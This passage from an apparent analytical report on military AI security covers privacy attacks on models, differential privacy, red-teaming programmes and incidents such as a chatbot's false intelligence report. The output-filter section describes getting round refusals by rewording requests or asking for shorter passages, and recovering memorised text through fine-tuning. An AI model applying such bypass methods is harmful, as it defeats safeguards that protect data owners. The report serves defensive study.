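The attack exploits the fact that a model usually has a lower loss on records it has seen. A low loss alone proves little, because some sentences are easy to predict. A strong attacker therefore trains many reference models, some with the record and some without, and compares the target's loss ℓ with the losses of both groups:

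Λ = p(ℓ | record included) / p(ℓ | record left out)

A large Λ suggests that the record was in the training data.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to test how well membership inference works. They attacked models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, trained from scratch on public web text. As in TrojAI, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With ordinary training, which uses each record once, the best attack score was 0.699, and the score against the largest model was only 0.553. Training a smaller model for two passes over half as much data raised the score from 0.620 to 0.744.

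Fine-tuning is riskier than original training. In a broader test by Noor and colleagues, several models fine-tuned without protection scored above 0.96, although some records in that test appeared up to 50 times. An enemy may therefore learn a great deal about the secret files an army added through fine-tuning, even if it learns little about the model's original training.

A membership test is a poor substitute for an extraction test, so an engineer who wants to know whether a model will reveal a grid reference has to try extracting it. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the two tests. In Noor's data, the score that had separated seen from unseen records so well hardly predicted which secrets the model would reveal (0.544).

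### Reconstructing images from a captured model

An enemy that recovers a detector's weights from a crashed drone can try model inversion, which looks for images that the model treats as typical of a class. One version uses a generator G, a separate network that turns a list of numbers z into a realistic picture, and searches for

z* = the z that maximises S(G(z))

where S is the captured model's score for, say, "launcher". The picture G(z*) may show what the model learned about launchers.

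In *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) built software that runs model inversion attacks and measures the resulting data leakage before an army deploys a model. The team, from the contractor Concurrent Technologies Corporation and the US Military Academy, cites the capture of models as one reason for the work. They first attacked models trained on STL-10, a public set of everyday photographs in ten classes, and then a model trained on a public set of military vehicle photographs in five classes: tanks, self-propelled artillery, air defence vehicles, and the BMP and BTR families of armoured vehicle.

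For each class, the software reconstructed 50 pictures and calculated four scores. The table shows the vehicle results for standard attack tools and for tools the team had first trained on the vehicle pictures.

| What the score measures | Standard tools | Specially trained tools |
|---|---|---|
| A second classifier recognises the class of the reconstruction | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| A written description of the reconstruction points to the right class | 14.6% | 27.7% |
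| A vision-language model picks the right class from a list | 25.8% | 33.2% |
| The attacker's own classifier is right after training on the reconstructions | 23.3% | 26.3% |
| Average | 40.9% | 46.0% |

These averages are less alarming than they look. Picking one of five classes at random would give 20%, so several of the scores are close to chance. The team attributes the 100% to the software keeping only reconstructions that the target model classifies correctly. According to the paper's figures, the attacker's classifier scored 69.8% on test pictures before training on the reconstructions and 24.9% afterwards, so an attacker would have done better without them.

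The average for the everyday photographs was about 69%, which the team counts as high risk, while both vehicle results fall in its low-risk band. The team attributes the difference partly to the vehicle model's low accuracy of about 70%, so a more accurate military model might leak more. The specially trained tools show a worst case that an enemy could hardly match, because the team trained them on the data the attack is meant to recover.

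None of the four scores measures whether a reconstruction resembles any particular training photograph, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether an enemy could recover, for example, a secret picture of a base. The vehicle photographs were also public, and it is not yet known how well the pipeline handles the infrared or radar images that a real system might use. An enemy could more plausibly learn the list of objects that a captured detector is trained to find, which would be valuable if it included a launcher that the enemy believed it had kept secret.

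### Copying a model through its answers

An enemy that has not captured the model can still train a copy on the model's answers, though the copy doesn't contain the secret training data. Owners try to detect copying by watching for unusual query patterns. PRADA, a defence from 2018, checks whether the differences between one user's successive queries follow a bell curve, as they tend to in ordinary use.

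Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, tested model extraction by several cooperating users. The researchers, mainly from the defence company Thales and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, presented the work at a military communications conference that May. Their target was a classifier with 98.4% accuracy on MNIST, a public dataset of small images of handwritten digits. The simulated attacker could divide 2,500 queries among 400 clients.

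In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were justified, and recall is the share of attack queries that the defence detected. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Attack and defence | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One client | 100% | 46.2% | 63.2% |
| 400 clients, each checked separately | None | 0% | 0% |
| 400 clients, all queries pooled | 100% | 83.1% | 90.8% |
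| All queries pooled, 99% of them harmless | 1.0% | 99.3% | 2.0% |

PRADA needs at least 50 queries from a client before it can run its test. With 400 clients, each sent only six or seven queries, so the test never ran. Pooling the queries solved this until the attacker hid the attack in harmless traffic. The pooled version then had a precision of 1%, the same as a defence that raised an alarm for every query, so it could hardly tell attack queries from harmless ones.

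To hide 2,500 queries as 1% of the traffic, however, the attacker has to send about 250,000 in total, or roughly 625 per client. That volume might go unnoticed on a public service, but it would stand out in a brigade with thirty analysts. The attacker would also need accounts on a closed military network. The result matters more for large shared networks such as NATO's, where many clients from different countries may use the same model.

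The experiment shows that an attacker can avoid detection, but it does not show that the theft succeeds, because Schwarzer and colleagues do not report how accurate the copy was. Handwritten digits are also far simpler than drone video. A copy of Lantern's detector would have to find vehicles as well as classify them, and making one would probably take many more queries.

### Differential privacy

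All these attacks except copying depend on particular records leaving a trace in the weights. Differential privacy limits that trace. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here δ is a tiny allowance for failure, and ε limits how much difference one record can make. Leaving δ aside, when ε = 1, including a record makes any result at most e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely. When ε = 8, the limit is e⁸, or about 3,000.

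Suppose an enemy estimates a 1% chance that Lantern trained on a certain report. With ε = 1, nothing the enemy learns from the model can raise that estimate above about 2.7%. With ε = 8, the limit is about 97%, so the guarantee rules out very little. Actual attacks may raise the estimate far less than the limit allows.

Engineers usually achieve differential privacy by changing how the model learns. At each training step, the software calculates the change gᵢ that each record would make to the weights, shortens any change longer than a limit C, and adds random noise to the total:

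total = Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise

Each record can change the weights by at most C in one step, and the added noise hides changes of that size. Limiting the changes without adding noise is unreliable. In Noor's experiment, it reduced extraction for some models, but at 50 repetitions it raised Gemma-3-1B's extraction rate from 61.7% to 83.3%.

The differential privacy guarantee covers a single record, but intelligence files often contain the same fact in several reports. If a fact appears in k reports, the limit for that fact is e^(kε). For an agent mentioned in 20 reports, a model trained with ε = 1 has an effective ε of 20, which allows a factor of about 485 million. The effective δ also grows. Bringing the total ε back to 1 would require ε = 0.05 per report and much more noise.

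A hospital can avoid this by treating all of a patient's documents as one record. An intelligence service would find that harder, because its reports may use different names for the same agent or not name the agent at all. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) describes common pitfalls in applying the mathematics. A buyer should at least ask what the seller counts as one record.

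Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, from scratch with differential privacy. Sinha, Mesnard, McKenna and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* that ε is at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, which allows one sequence to change the probability of a training result by a factor of about 7.4. But a document could enter the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as separate. For a sequence with seven copies, the effective ε is 14 and the factor is about 1.2 million.

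Google tested roughly a million samples of the training data and detected no memorisation. Diwan, Wang and Alabi object in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that this test probably missed the sequences the model was most likely to memorise. The objection seems right, because a random sample would contain few heavily repeated passages.

Noor's results are more encouraging because they include repeated secrets. With ε = 5, the team recovered no secrets in 9,600 attempts across four models. Of these attempts, 960 targeted secrets with 50 copies, for which the formal limit is e²⁵⁰, too large to guarantee any protection. The noise evidently protected the secrets from these attacks better than the formal limit guarantees, but Noor and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might still succeed.

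The noise also makes models less useful. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy fell from 78.8% to 47.4%. VaultGemma's fell from 54.1% to 32.4%, about the same as guessing among the three answers. Training settings chosen for noisy data might reduce this drop in accuracy. Even before fine-tuning, VaultGemma performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

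Protecting one stage of training does not protect another. When Noor's team fine-tuned VaultGemma without noise, it revealed 45.8% of the secrets that appeared 50 times in the training data. Conversely, Sinha and colleagues point out that private fine-tuning does not erase what a model memorised earlier.

Differential privacy suits tasks in which no single record matters, such as learning the usual language of supply requests. It is a poor fit for an intelligence assistant, because an analyst may want a fact that appears in only one report, and the noise added during training is meant to stop the model from learning it. Retrieval, which keeps the report out of the weights, is a better way to supply such facts.

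### Output filters and unlearning

An owner who has already trained a model on secrets can try to stop it from repeating them. Commercial developers train models to refuse requests for text they should not repeat, and add filters that block known text. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, Gemini's filter sometimes returned empty answers, but changing the request and settings restored the text. Asking Claude for shorter passages avoided its refusals. GPT-4.1 was the most resistant, but it sometimes answered a request it had refused earlier. Blocking exact secrets also requires a list of them, which could itself be stolen.

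These measures hide memorised text without removing it. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full prose. The models then reproduced parts of books that were not in the fine-tuning data, including verbatim passages of more than 460 words. Without the fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. For the two closed models, the team needed only the fine-tuning services that the models' developers offer to customers.

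Llama-3.1-405B provided a clearer test because its developer published versions from before and after its training as an assistant. The earlier version readily reproduced the books, but the assistant version hardly did. Fine-tuning the assistant version on one novelist's work made it reproduce most of the text.

The paper's best-known claim, that models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, is much weaker. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, points out that the measure counts matches of only five words, pooled over 100 answers to each prompt, and that the plot summaries may reveal some of the wording. The summaries cannot explain the whole result, since the unmodified GPT-4o, given similar ones, produced matches for only about 7% of the text.

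When models were fine-tuned on one author's work and tested on that of others, matching text averaged 48.5% of a book, but only 5.6% of those matches, or about 2.7% of a book, were in passages of 50 words or more. Some leaks were much larger, and GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in long passages. Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine. The main lesson for an army is that a contractor with permission to fine-tune a model may be able to recover secrets that the model refuses to reveal to its users.

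Unlearning tries to change the weights so that the memorised text is gone. A common approach looks for weights that minimise

L(documents to keep) − λ L(documents to forget)

where L is the loss and λ sets how strongly the model should forget. The second term makes the model bad at predicting the unwanted documents. But a model can achieve this by avoiding certain words while keeping the information in a form that other prompts or further training bring back. A test that only asks for the original words would miss this. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) cites a 2025 position paper by Thaker and colleagues whose title calls unlearning benchmarks "weak measures of progress".

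A harder test would be to fine-tune the model on unrelated text after unlearning and then try to extract the documents again. Liu's team did this with models that had been through ordinary assistant training, not unlearning. The results therefore give reason to suspect that unlearning methods can fail this way, but they don't prove that all of them do.

The reliable way to remove secrets from a model is to retrain it without the documents that contain them. This is affordable for a model fine-tuned on a few thousand reports, because engineers can return to the original weights and repeat only the fine-tuning. It is far more expensive if the secrets were in the original training data. Retraining also leaves the secrets in old copies of the weights, including any on a drone that the enemy has already recovered.

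## Operational tests and incidents in military use

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far, usually on models they had chosen and under conditions they controlled. According to DARPA's *SABER*, a programme description from the Pentagon's research agency, adversarial attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", so the risks to AI on the battlefield remain largely unknown.

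Because this statement is public, it leaves out any secret demonstrations. It also covers only technical attacks, such as computed patches, poisoned data and stolen models. People have beaten learned systems outdoors by much simpler means, including in one of DARPA's own projects.

### SABER

DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) announced SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a 24-month programme to build a red team that can test finished military systems where soldiers would use them.

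The programme has four stages, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. The first four months are for planning. The red team then spends nine months attacking a ground vehicle that drives itself across rough country, and another nine attacking a drone. Each nine-month exercise includes four field experiments. The last two months are for writing up the methods.

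The red team combines physical attacks, attacks on the model, hacking, and electronic warfare such as jamming. Bastian (2025), the army officer who manages the programme, states in his slide presentation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* that no earlier work had combined all four. His diagram marks eight places to attack, including the scene in front of the sensors, the training database and the feed that carries pictures to the finished model. An attack counts only if it affects the AI. For example, the team may hack a camera to corrupt the pictures the vehicle's model receives, but gets no credit for just cutting the vehicle's radio link.

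Bastian's slides also define a score for the red team:

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. The ground vehicle's performance is its average speed, so an attack that slows it from 20 to 10 kilometres an hour gives P = 0.5. T and C are the time and money the attack took, each on a standard scale. The three θs add up to 1 and set how much each factor counts. DARPA wants R to be 10% above its starting value by the second experiment, 20% by the third and 40% by the fourth.

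If the three factors count equally and all start at 0.5, R equals 2. If the team then halves the time an attack takes, R rises to 2.4, which meets the 20% target even though the vehicle goes no slower. A published R would therefore be hard to interpret without P. The slides also list the drone's mission failure rate as the measure under attack. Using that rate would lower R as attacks improved, so DARPA presumably means the success rate.

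Some of the planned tests would fill gaps in the published experiments. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team must consider several sensors at once, and the exercises will include poisoned data and attacks that vary in how hard they are to detect. The attackers' knowledge will range from white-box access to a "hidden-box" level, which presumably means they cannot query the model.

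No SABER results were public in early December 2026, and they may stay secret. The program is classified Secret, and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish anything. The latest public news is a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems, reported in February in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). If the 24 months began with that award, the ground exercise would end in early 2027 and the drone exercise late that year.

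### Marines and a cardboard box

The best-known field test comes from Squad X, an earlier DARPA project that gave infantry squads robots and sensors to watch their surroundings. DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) describes trials with Marines in the Californian desert and names Phil Root as the programme's manager. In his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts what Root told him about a test of a detector meant to recognise people approaching a squad.

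A squad of Marines walked around in front of the robot for six days to give it training data, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch the robot without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and giggled audibly the whole way, and another stripped a fir tree and walked behind it. The robot stood in the middle of a roundabout, so the Marines could approach from any side, according to HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*.

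This was an evasion attack that required no computer. The detector had learned what walking people look like, but its training data included no somersaults. Scharre calls this problem distributional shift, which means that a model trained on one kind of data has to interpret another. Weather and unfamiliar terrain cause such shifts, and an enemy can also cause them deliberately.

The Marines did have a big advantage, because they had apparently supplied the training data themselves, so they knew what the detector had learned and could behave differently. An enemy would have to guess or experiment.

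The test is also known only from one official's anecdote, and it had no control. According to the published accounts, the detector could recognise a person walking, but they give no figures, so it may have been poor at detecting anyone. With all eight approaches undetected, the true detection rate could still have been as high as 31% at 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for the decals on model vehicles. The limit is higher if each pair counts as one attempt.

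Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, and AI has improved a great deal since then. A current detector, trained on people in many more positions, would probably catch the somersaults. The cardboard box is harder because none of the person inside is visible. A human sentry notices it because boxes don't normally move across a road. To do the same, a system would have to detect odd movement instead of people.

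### Striped trucks and tyres on bombers

In June 2026, pictures appeared of Russian military trucks painted with bold black-and-white stripes. Ukraine was then using drones to attack supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, experts said the paint was meant to confuse the drones' AI.

The photographs show the painted stripes. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed defence technology initiative, confirmed that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adapting, but declined to give specifics. Outside experts have only inferred the purpose of the stripes, and no public data show whether they work. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy told RFE/RL that the stripes would certainly affect a detector if its training pictures contained no such patterns. This is plausible, but he was not describing a test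 on a Ukrainian drone.

There are also reasons to doubt that the paint helps much. Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems* points out that many drones carry thermal cameras, which paint may hardly affect, and that people can see a striped truck more easily than a green one. Brave1's spokesman said that a human always authorises a strike. If the operator is watching the video, the stripes may even help the operator spot a military target, since military and civilian trucks share these roads and few civilians would paint theirs like that. The stripes would be more useful as protection if the operator only looked at vehicles the software had already flagged.

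Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, expects any one paint pattern to work only briefly. Ukraine would retrain its software on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, and Russia would then change the paint. A truck with swirls has already appeared. Russia would thus partly determine what goes into Ukraine's next training set, as an enemy could with Lantern's monthly retraining.

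Testing whether the stripes work would require comparing how often the same drones find striped and plain trucks on the same roads. Ukraine may have this data but has good reason not to publish it.

The evidence that Russia puts tyres on aircraft to confuse missile seekers is weaker than some headlines suggest. Satellite pictures from 2023 show tyres laid across the wings of bombers. In 2024, The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reported that Schuyler Moore, a senior American military technologist, had confirmed this purpose. In the remark quoted by Business Insider, Moore called a plane seen from above a "classic unclassified example" and said that tyres on the wings give many computer vision models difficulty. She was describing a known weakness of such models, and the quoted remark doesn't refer to Russian intentions or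 to any missile that missed.

It is unclear whether Russia put tyres on its bombers to confuse machine learning systems. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* suggested that the tyres might break up an aircraft's infrared signature and so confuse missiles that compare sensor images with a stored image, but such matching doesn't require machine learning. Other observers thought the tyres were simply shields.

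### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that a false intelligence report had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran. It is the most serious public case of AI misleading a military, and it involved no known enemy action.

An analyst at US Special Operations Command had intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. According to Ynetnews's detailed account of the CNN report, the analyst put this information into a chatbot. The system combined public sources with secret signals intelligence from government databases and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

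In response to the report, the military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They called off the operation after finding that the analyst had prepared the report with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

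The second use of AI may have been as important as the first. A chatbot's answer on a screen invites some suspicion, but a report in the usual format looks as if an analyst has weighed the sources, and commanders are used to relying on such reports. Formatting the answer as a report removed the most obvious sign that the conclusion needed checking, without adding any evidence for it.

The story rests on four anonymous sources. US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and the Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not respond to CNN, according to Ynetnews. It is not publicly known what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The type of chatbot may matter little, since a former senior official quoted in Hindustan Times'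 *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* described the internal tools as mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick".

Some accounts of the incident also add details. The headline of TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* mentions nuclear arms on board, although the false report concerned components. Bresnick and Probasco write that the ship was supposedly taking the components to Iran, but according to The Straits Times, CNN did not specify the ship's destination.

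One source told CNN that there had been other such cases. Officials also said that the American military and intelligence services have no single set of rules for verifying information from AI before using it in operations. Veteran intelligence officials added that AI increases the pressure to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts may trust it too easily.

### Could anyone have told an error from an attack?

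The accounts of this case describe a hallucination, meaning false but credible information that a model produces. Nobody has alleged tampering, but an attack could have looked the same.

If an enemy had posted a forged cargo list online and the chatbot had merged it with the secret intercepts, the analyst would have received an equally confident answer and turned it into an equally official report. A hidden instruction in a web page could have produced the same report. In each case, officials who checked the claim against reliable intelligence would have learned that it was false, but not what had caused the error.

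To find the cause, investigators would need the analyst's exact question, every document the chatbot retrieved and the version of the model that answered. They could then repeat the question, leaving out one source at a time. If the nuclear components disappeared from the answer whenever a certain web page was missing, that page would be worth investigating. If they still appeared with all public sources removed, the model had more likely misread the manifest or the intercepts. The investigators would have to run each test many times, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question.

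Even a false web page would not prove an attack. Suppose that 1% of false reports come from manipulation. Suppose also that investigators find a public page with the false claim in 90% of those cases, and in 5% of honest errors, because the web contains many mistakes. The chance of manipulation after finding such a page is then

0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%

Asking the chatbot to explain its answer would add little, since models' explanations often leave out what changed their answers. The press accounts mention no record of what the chatbot retrieved. According to TechRadar, it is also unclear which checks the report went through before it reached the boarding party, or whether the analyst knew the chatbot had introduced an error.

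The officials did not need to know the cause to stop the boarding. Checking a claim against the original evidence works against both errors and attacks, unless the enemy has forged that evidence too. The cause matters more afterwards. If the chatbot made a mistake, better training for analysts might prevent another. If an enemy planted the claim, every other report that used the same source is suspect, and the government has to work out who did it. Blaming a rival for a chatbot's mistake could itself start a crisis. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office, examines how attacks on military AI could affect attribution and escalation, and finds that the subject has received little attention.

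### Data as a military target

Bresnick and Probasco argued in November 2026 that enemies will increasingly attack the data behind military decisions. Armed forces adopt decision-support systems because they believe the systems work, and this makes the systems worth attacking. An enemy can attack the networks, data centres and undersea cables these systems depend on, or corrupt the data they use.

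Bresnick and Probasco argue that armed forces control their own sensors and spies, but decision-support systems generally work better with more data, which creates pressure to add commercial and public sources that outsiders can influence. AI also makes it cheap to forge images and documents in large numbers. They warn that an attacker who intends only to fool a targeting system may end up causing economic losses, civilian harm or escalation.

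The example of the Chinese ship shows that a false conclusion from mixed data can get as far as a boarding party. It is poor evidence that enemies are attacking data, because nobody has alleged an attack, and the public accounts do not establish whether the chatbot's error came from a public or a secret source.

Some evidence suggests that plenty of false material is available for such systems to collect. Mary O'Brien, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, cited a count of 37,000 pieces of AI-generated or manipulated content in the first week of the recent escalation with Iran, with 145 million views, according to SC Media's *'The Flip'*. The count comes from Cyabra, a company she advises. It covers content that people could see online and doesn't show that any of it entered a military system.

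More usefully, O'Brien pointed out that integrity checks in computer security show only whether anyone has altered the data. Integrity "has never meant true," she said. A digital fingerprint can prove that a cargo list is the same file that Lantern collected last Tuesday, but a list forged before then would also pass. Checking the contents requires a second source that the forger does not control, such as a photograph of the ship being loaded.

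Excluding public sources would avoid much of this risk, but it would also exclude information that sometimes appears there first. After an explosion near her base in Kabul in 2014, O'Brien found the location and early casualty estimates on Twitter while official channels still had no information.

The Atlantic Council is less inclined to treat AI as a special cause of war. It concludes that escalation depends on effects on the ground, not on whether a system uses AI, though it accepts that AI's speed and opacity leave more room for miscalculation. The ship case fits both parts of this view. China would have reacted to the boarding whatever its cause, but an analyst working by hand might have reached the false conclusion more slowly or not at all.

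### Why so few attacks are known

There may be few known attacks on military learned systems because attacks are rare, because governments keep them secret, or because nobody notices them.

The argument that attacks are rare is strongest for computed attacks on target recognition. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) found that many attacks meant to hide objects are infeasible in operations, because the attacker needs to know too much and has no practical way to deliver the attack. Well-tried methods can hide objects without attacking the model. The cardboard box and the striped trucks fit this explanation, since neither required anyone to know the detector's weights. The RAND study is not fully independent of the failed patch trial in the desert, because Hartnett led that trial and several of the same people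 worked on both.

Rarity is a weaker explanation when attacks come through text, since anyone can put a false document or a hidden instruction on a web page. RAND published its study in December 2022, before chatbots were common in military offices. SABER will not fill this gap because it excludes language models, even though the most serious public incident involved a chatbot.

The public record is almost certainly incomplete, because both attackers and victims have reasons for secrecy. An attacker who reveals a working method helps the enemy fix the weakness, and a victim who admits an attack tells the attacker that it worked. The case of the Chinese ship became public only months later, through anonymous sources. Conti's proposal on the Lieber Institute's site to poison Chinese and Russian training data would be a covert operation if adopted, but it is not evidence that anyone has done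 this. Given the secrecy, there could be many undisclosed attacks or none.

Failure to notice manipulation is the hardest explanation to test. If a launcher that was missing from the map later fires, people will naturally assume the detector made an ordinary mistake.

A simple calculation shows how little the absence of public cases proves. Suppose that armed forces recognise one attack in ten for what it is, and that one in ten of those becomes public. Each attack then has a 1% chance of becoming known. If there have been 40 independent attacks, the chance that the public knows of none is

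0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67%

With 500 attacks, the chance that none would be known is less than 1%. On these assumptions, the lack of known cases is evidence against hundreds of attacks but hardly any evidence against dozens. If armed forces recognise only one attack in a hundred, even 500 could easily have stayed unknown.

An armed force could reduce this uncertainty by checking a random sample of its systems' outputs against the original video and documents, including outputs nobody doubts. This would at least show how often the systems are wrong, and investigators could then look for the causes of the errors. The sample would have to include footage in which the detector marked nothing, because a successfully hidden launcher would be in that footage.

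## Audits and breaches of pooled military data

Comparing a system's outputs with the original video can reveal a manipulated answer but not theft, because copying a file leaves the outputs unchanged. To find out how much a thief could take, auditors have to check which data each user can open. The US Army did this in 2025 with the prototype of a new battlefield network, and the unfavorable results leaked.

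### The Army memo

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) replaces separate Army systems for artillery, logistics and airspace with one body of data that every application can use. Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, won a $100 million contract for a prototype and built it with partners including Palantir and Microsoft. Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's chief technology officer, who was responsible for authorising the prototype, assessed its security in an internal memo dated 5 September 2025.

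"We cannot control who sees what," the memo said, according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*. Any authorised user could open all applications and data, regardless of their clearance or whether their job required it. The system did not log what users did. It also ran third-party applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws still to be assessed. Chiulli wanted the Army to treat the system as "very high risk" because an adversary could gain lasting, undetected access.

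These problems make one another worse. A flaw in any application may let an intruder in, the intruder can then reach everything because there are no access rules, and nobody can say afterwards what the intruder took because there is no log. In *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau quotes Chiulli, who also wrote of "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without oversight.

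The flaw counts are the weakest part of the memo. Code scanners typically flag many faults that no attacker could use, so only a handful of the 200 flaws awaiting assessment may be exploitable. The missing access rules are harder to dismiss, since anyone with an account could have confirmed the problem by opening a file they weren't authorized to read.

The memo describes a weakness rather than a breach. Nobody has publicly reported an intrusion into the prototype, but because the system keeps no log, the lack of reports is only weak evidence that none occurred.

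Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir replied that "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform." That may be true, but it answers a narrower complaint than Chiulli's. The assembled system could still let every user open every file even if no component had a flaw.

In *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025), Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the review had helped the developers find weaknesses and "put mitigations in place". The headline's claim that the Army resolved the risks goes further than Garciga's statement, since a mitigation reduces a risk but may leave its cause in place. *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2* (dev.ua) reports that an exercise with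 the prototype went ahead without delay on 15 September. In ten days, developers could have switched on some access rules or removed an application, but they probably could not have assessed and repaired more than 600 flagged flaws.

### NGC2 since the memo

Until June 2026 the Army was testing two versions of NGC2, Anduril's with the 4th Infantry Division and Lockheed Martin's with the 25th. On 22 June it chose a common data layer for both, led by Anduril with software from Palantir and a smaller company, Raft. The official announcement, *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (U.S. Army, 2026), does not mention access control or logging. The common layer has a practical benefit but also adds a security risk, because a flaw in it could affect both divisions instead of only one.

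About 10,000 soldiers used NGC2 in the Mojave Desert in July. By then it had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. Joe Welch, the official in charge of modernising command systems, told reporters that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. If so, the Army has answered the complaint about unassessed applications. In recent testing, monitoring software detected one application behaving oddly and automatically cut it off while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it.

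This is real progress, but detecting a misbehaving application does not record what people read. A thief with a valid account who opens files one at a time may cause no unusual behaviour in any application. In their remarks to Axios, the officials mentioned "layered security controls" behind a single login but did not say whether those controls stop a supply clerk from opening an intelligence report.

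An August audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress, focused on schedule and cost. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) does mention an Army test report on an exercise in January and February. That report listed a review of system vulnerabilities among the subjects for future tests, so at least part of the security testing remained to be done several months after the Army said it had dealt with the memo.

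Meanwhile, the network is growing. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, called it "ready, but not done" in DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). III Armored Corps in Texas began receiving the basic layers in September. In October the Army awarded Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, beginning with I Corps, which commands four divisions in the Pacific (Lawrence, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, 2026). According to GAO, the tentative goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032.

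The Army may well have fixed the access rules and the logging, but the only public evidence for this is the Army's own statement. An outside auditor could check much of this in an afternoon by logging in with a low clearance, trying to open a hundred files that the account should not reach, and then looking for those attempts in the log.

### What one account has yielded before

The table lists five earlier cases in which somebody obtained or revealed sensitive government or military data. The figures for the last four come from court cases, official inquiries and press reports.

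| Case | Records or documents | Route | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Office of Personnel Management, found in 2015 | 21.5 million background investigations, 4.2 million personnel files, 5.6 million people's fingerprints | A contractor's login | About $238 million for identity protection by around 2017, and $4.8 million in compensation |
| Chelsea Manning, 2010 | More than 700,000 documents | An army analyst's own account | No public total |
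| Edward Snowden, 2013 | About 1.5 million documents, on a congressional estimate | A contractor's administrator access | "Hundreds of millions of dollars", on the same estimate |
| Jack Teixeira, 2022–23 | Hundreds of documents | An air force IT worker's own account | No public total |
| Strava map, 2018 | More than three trillion location points | The company published the map | No public total |

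The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps records on American federal workers and, in 2015, also held the files of people who had applied for security clearances. In May 2014 an intruder logged in with a contractor's credentials and installed malicious software, according to the *Cyber Aware Case Study* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. OPM was watching a different intruder at the time. It expelled that one but did not notice the second, who took data until March 2015. Most officials attribute the theft to China.

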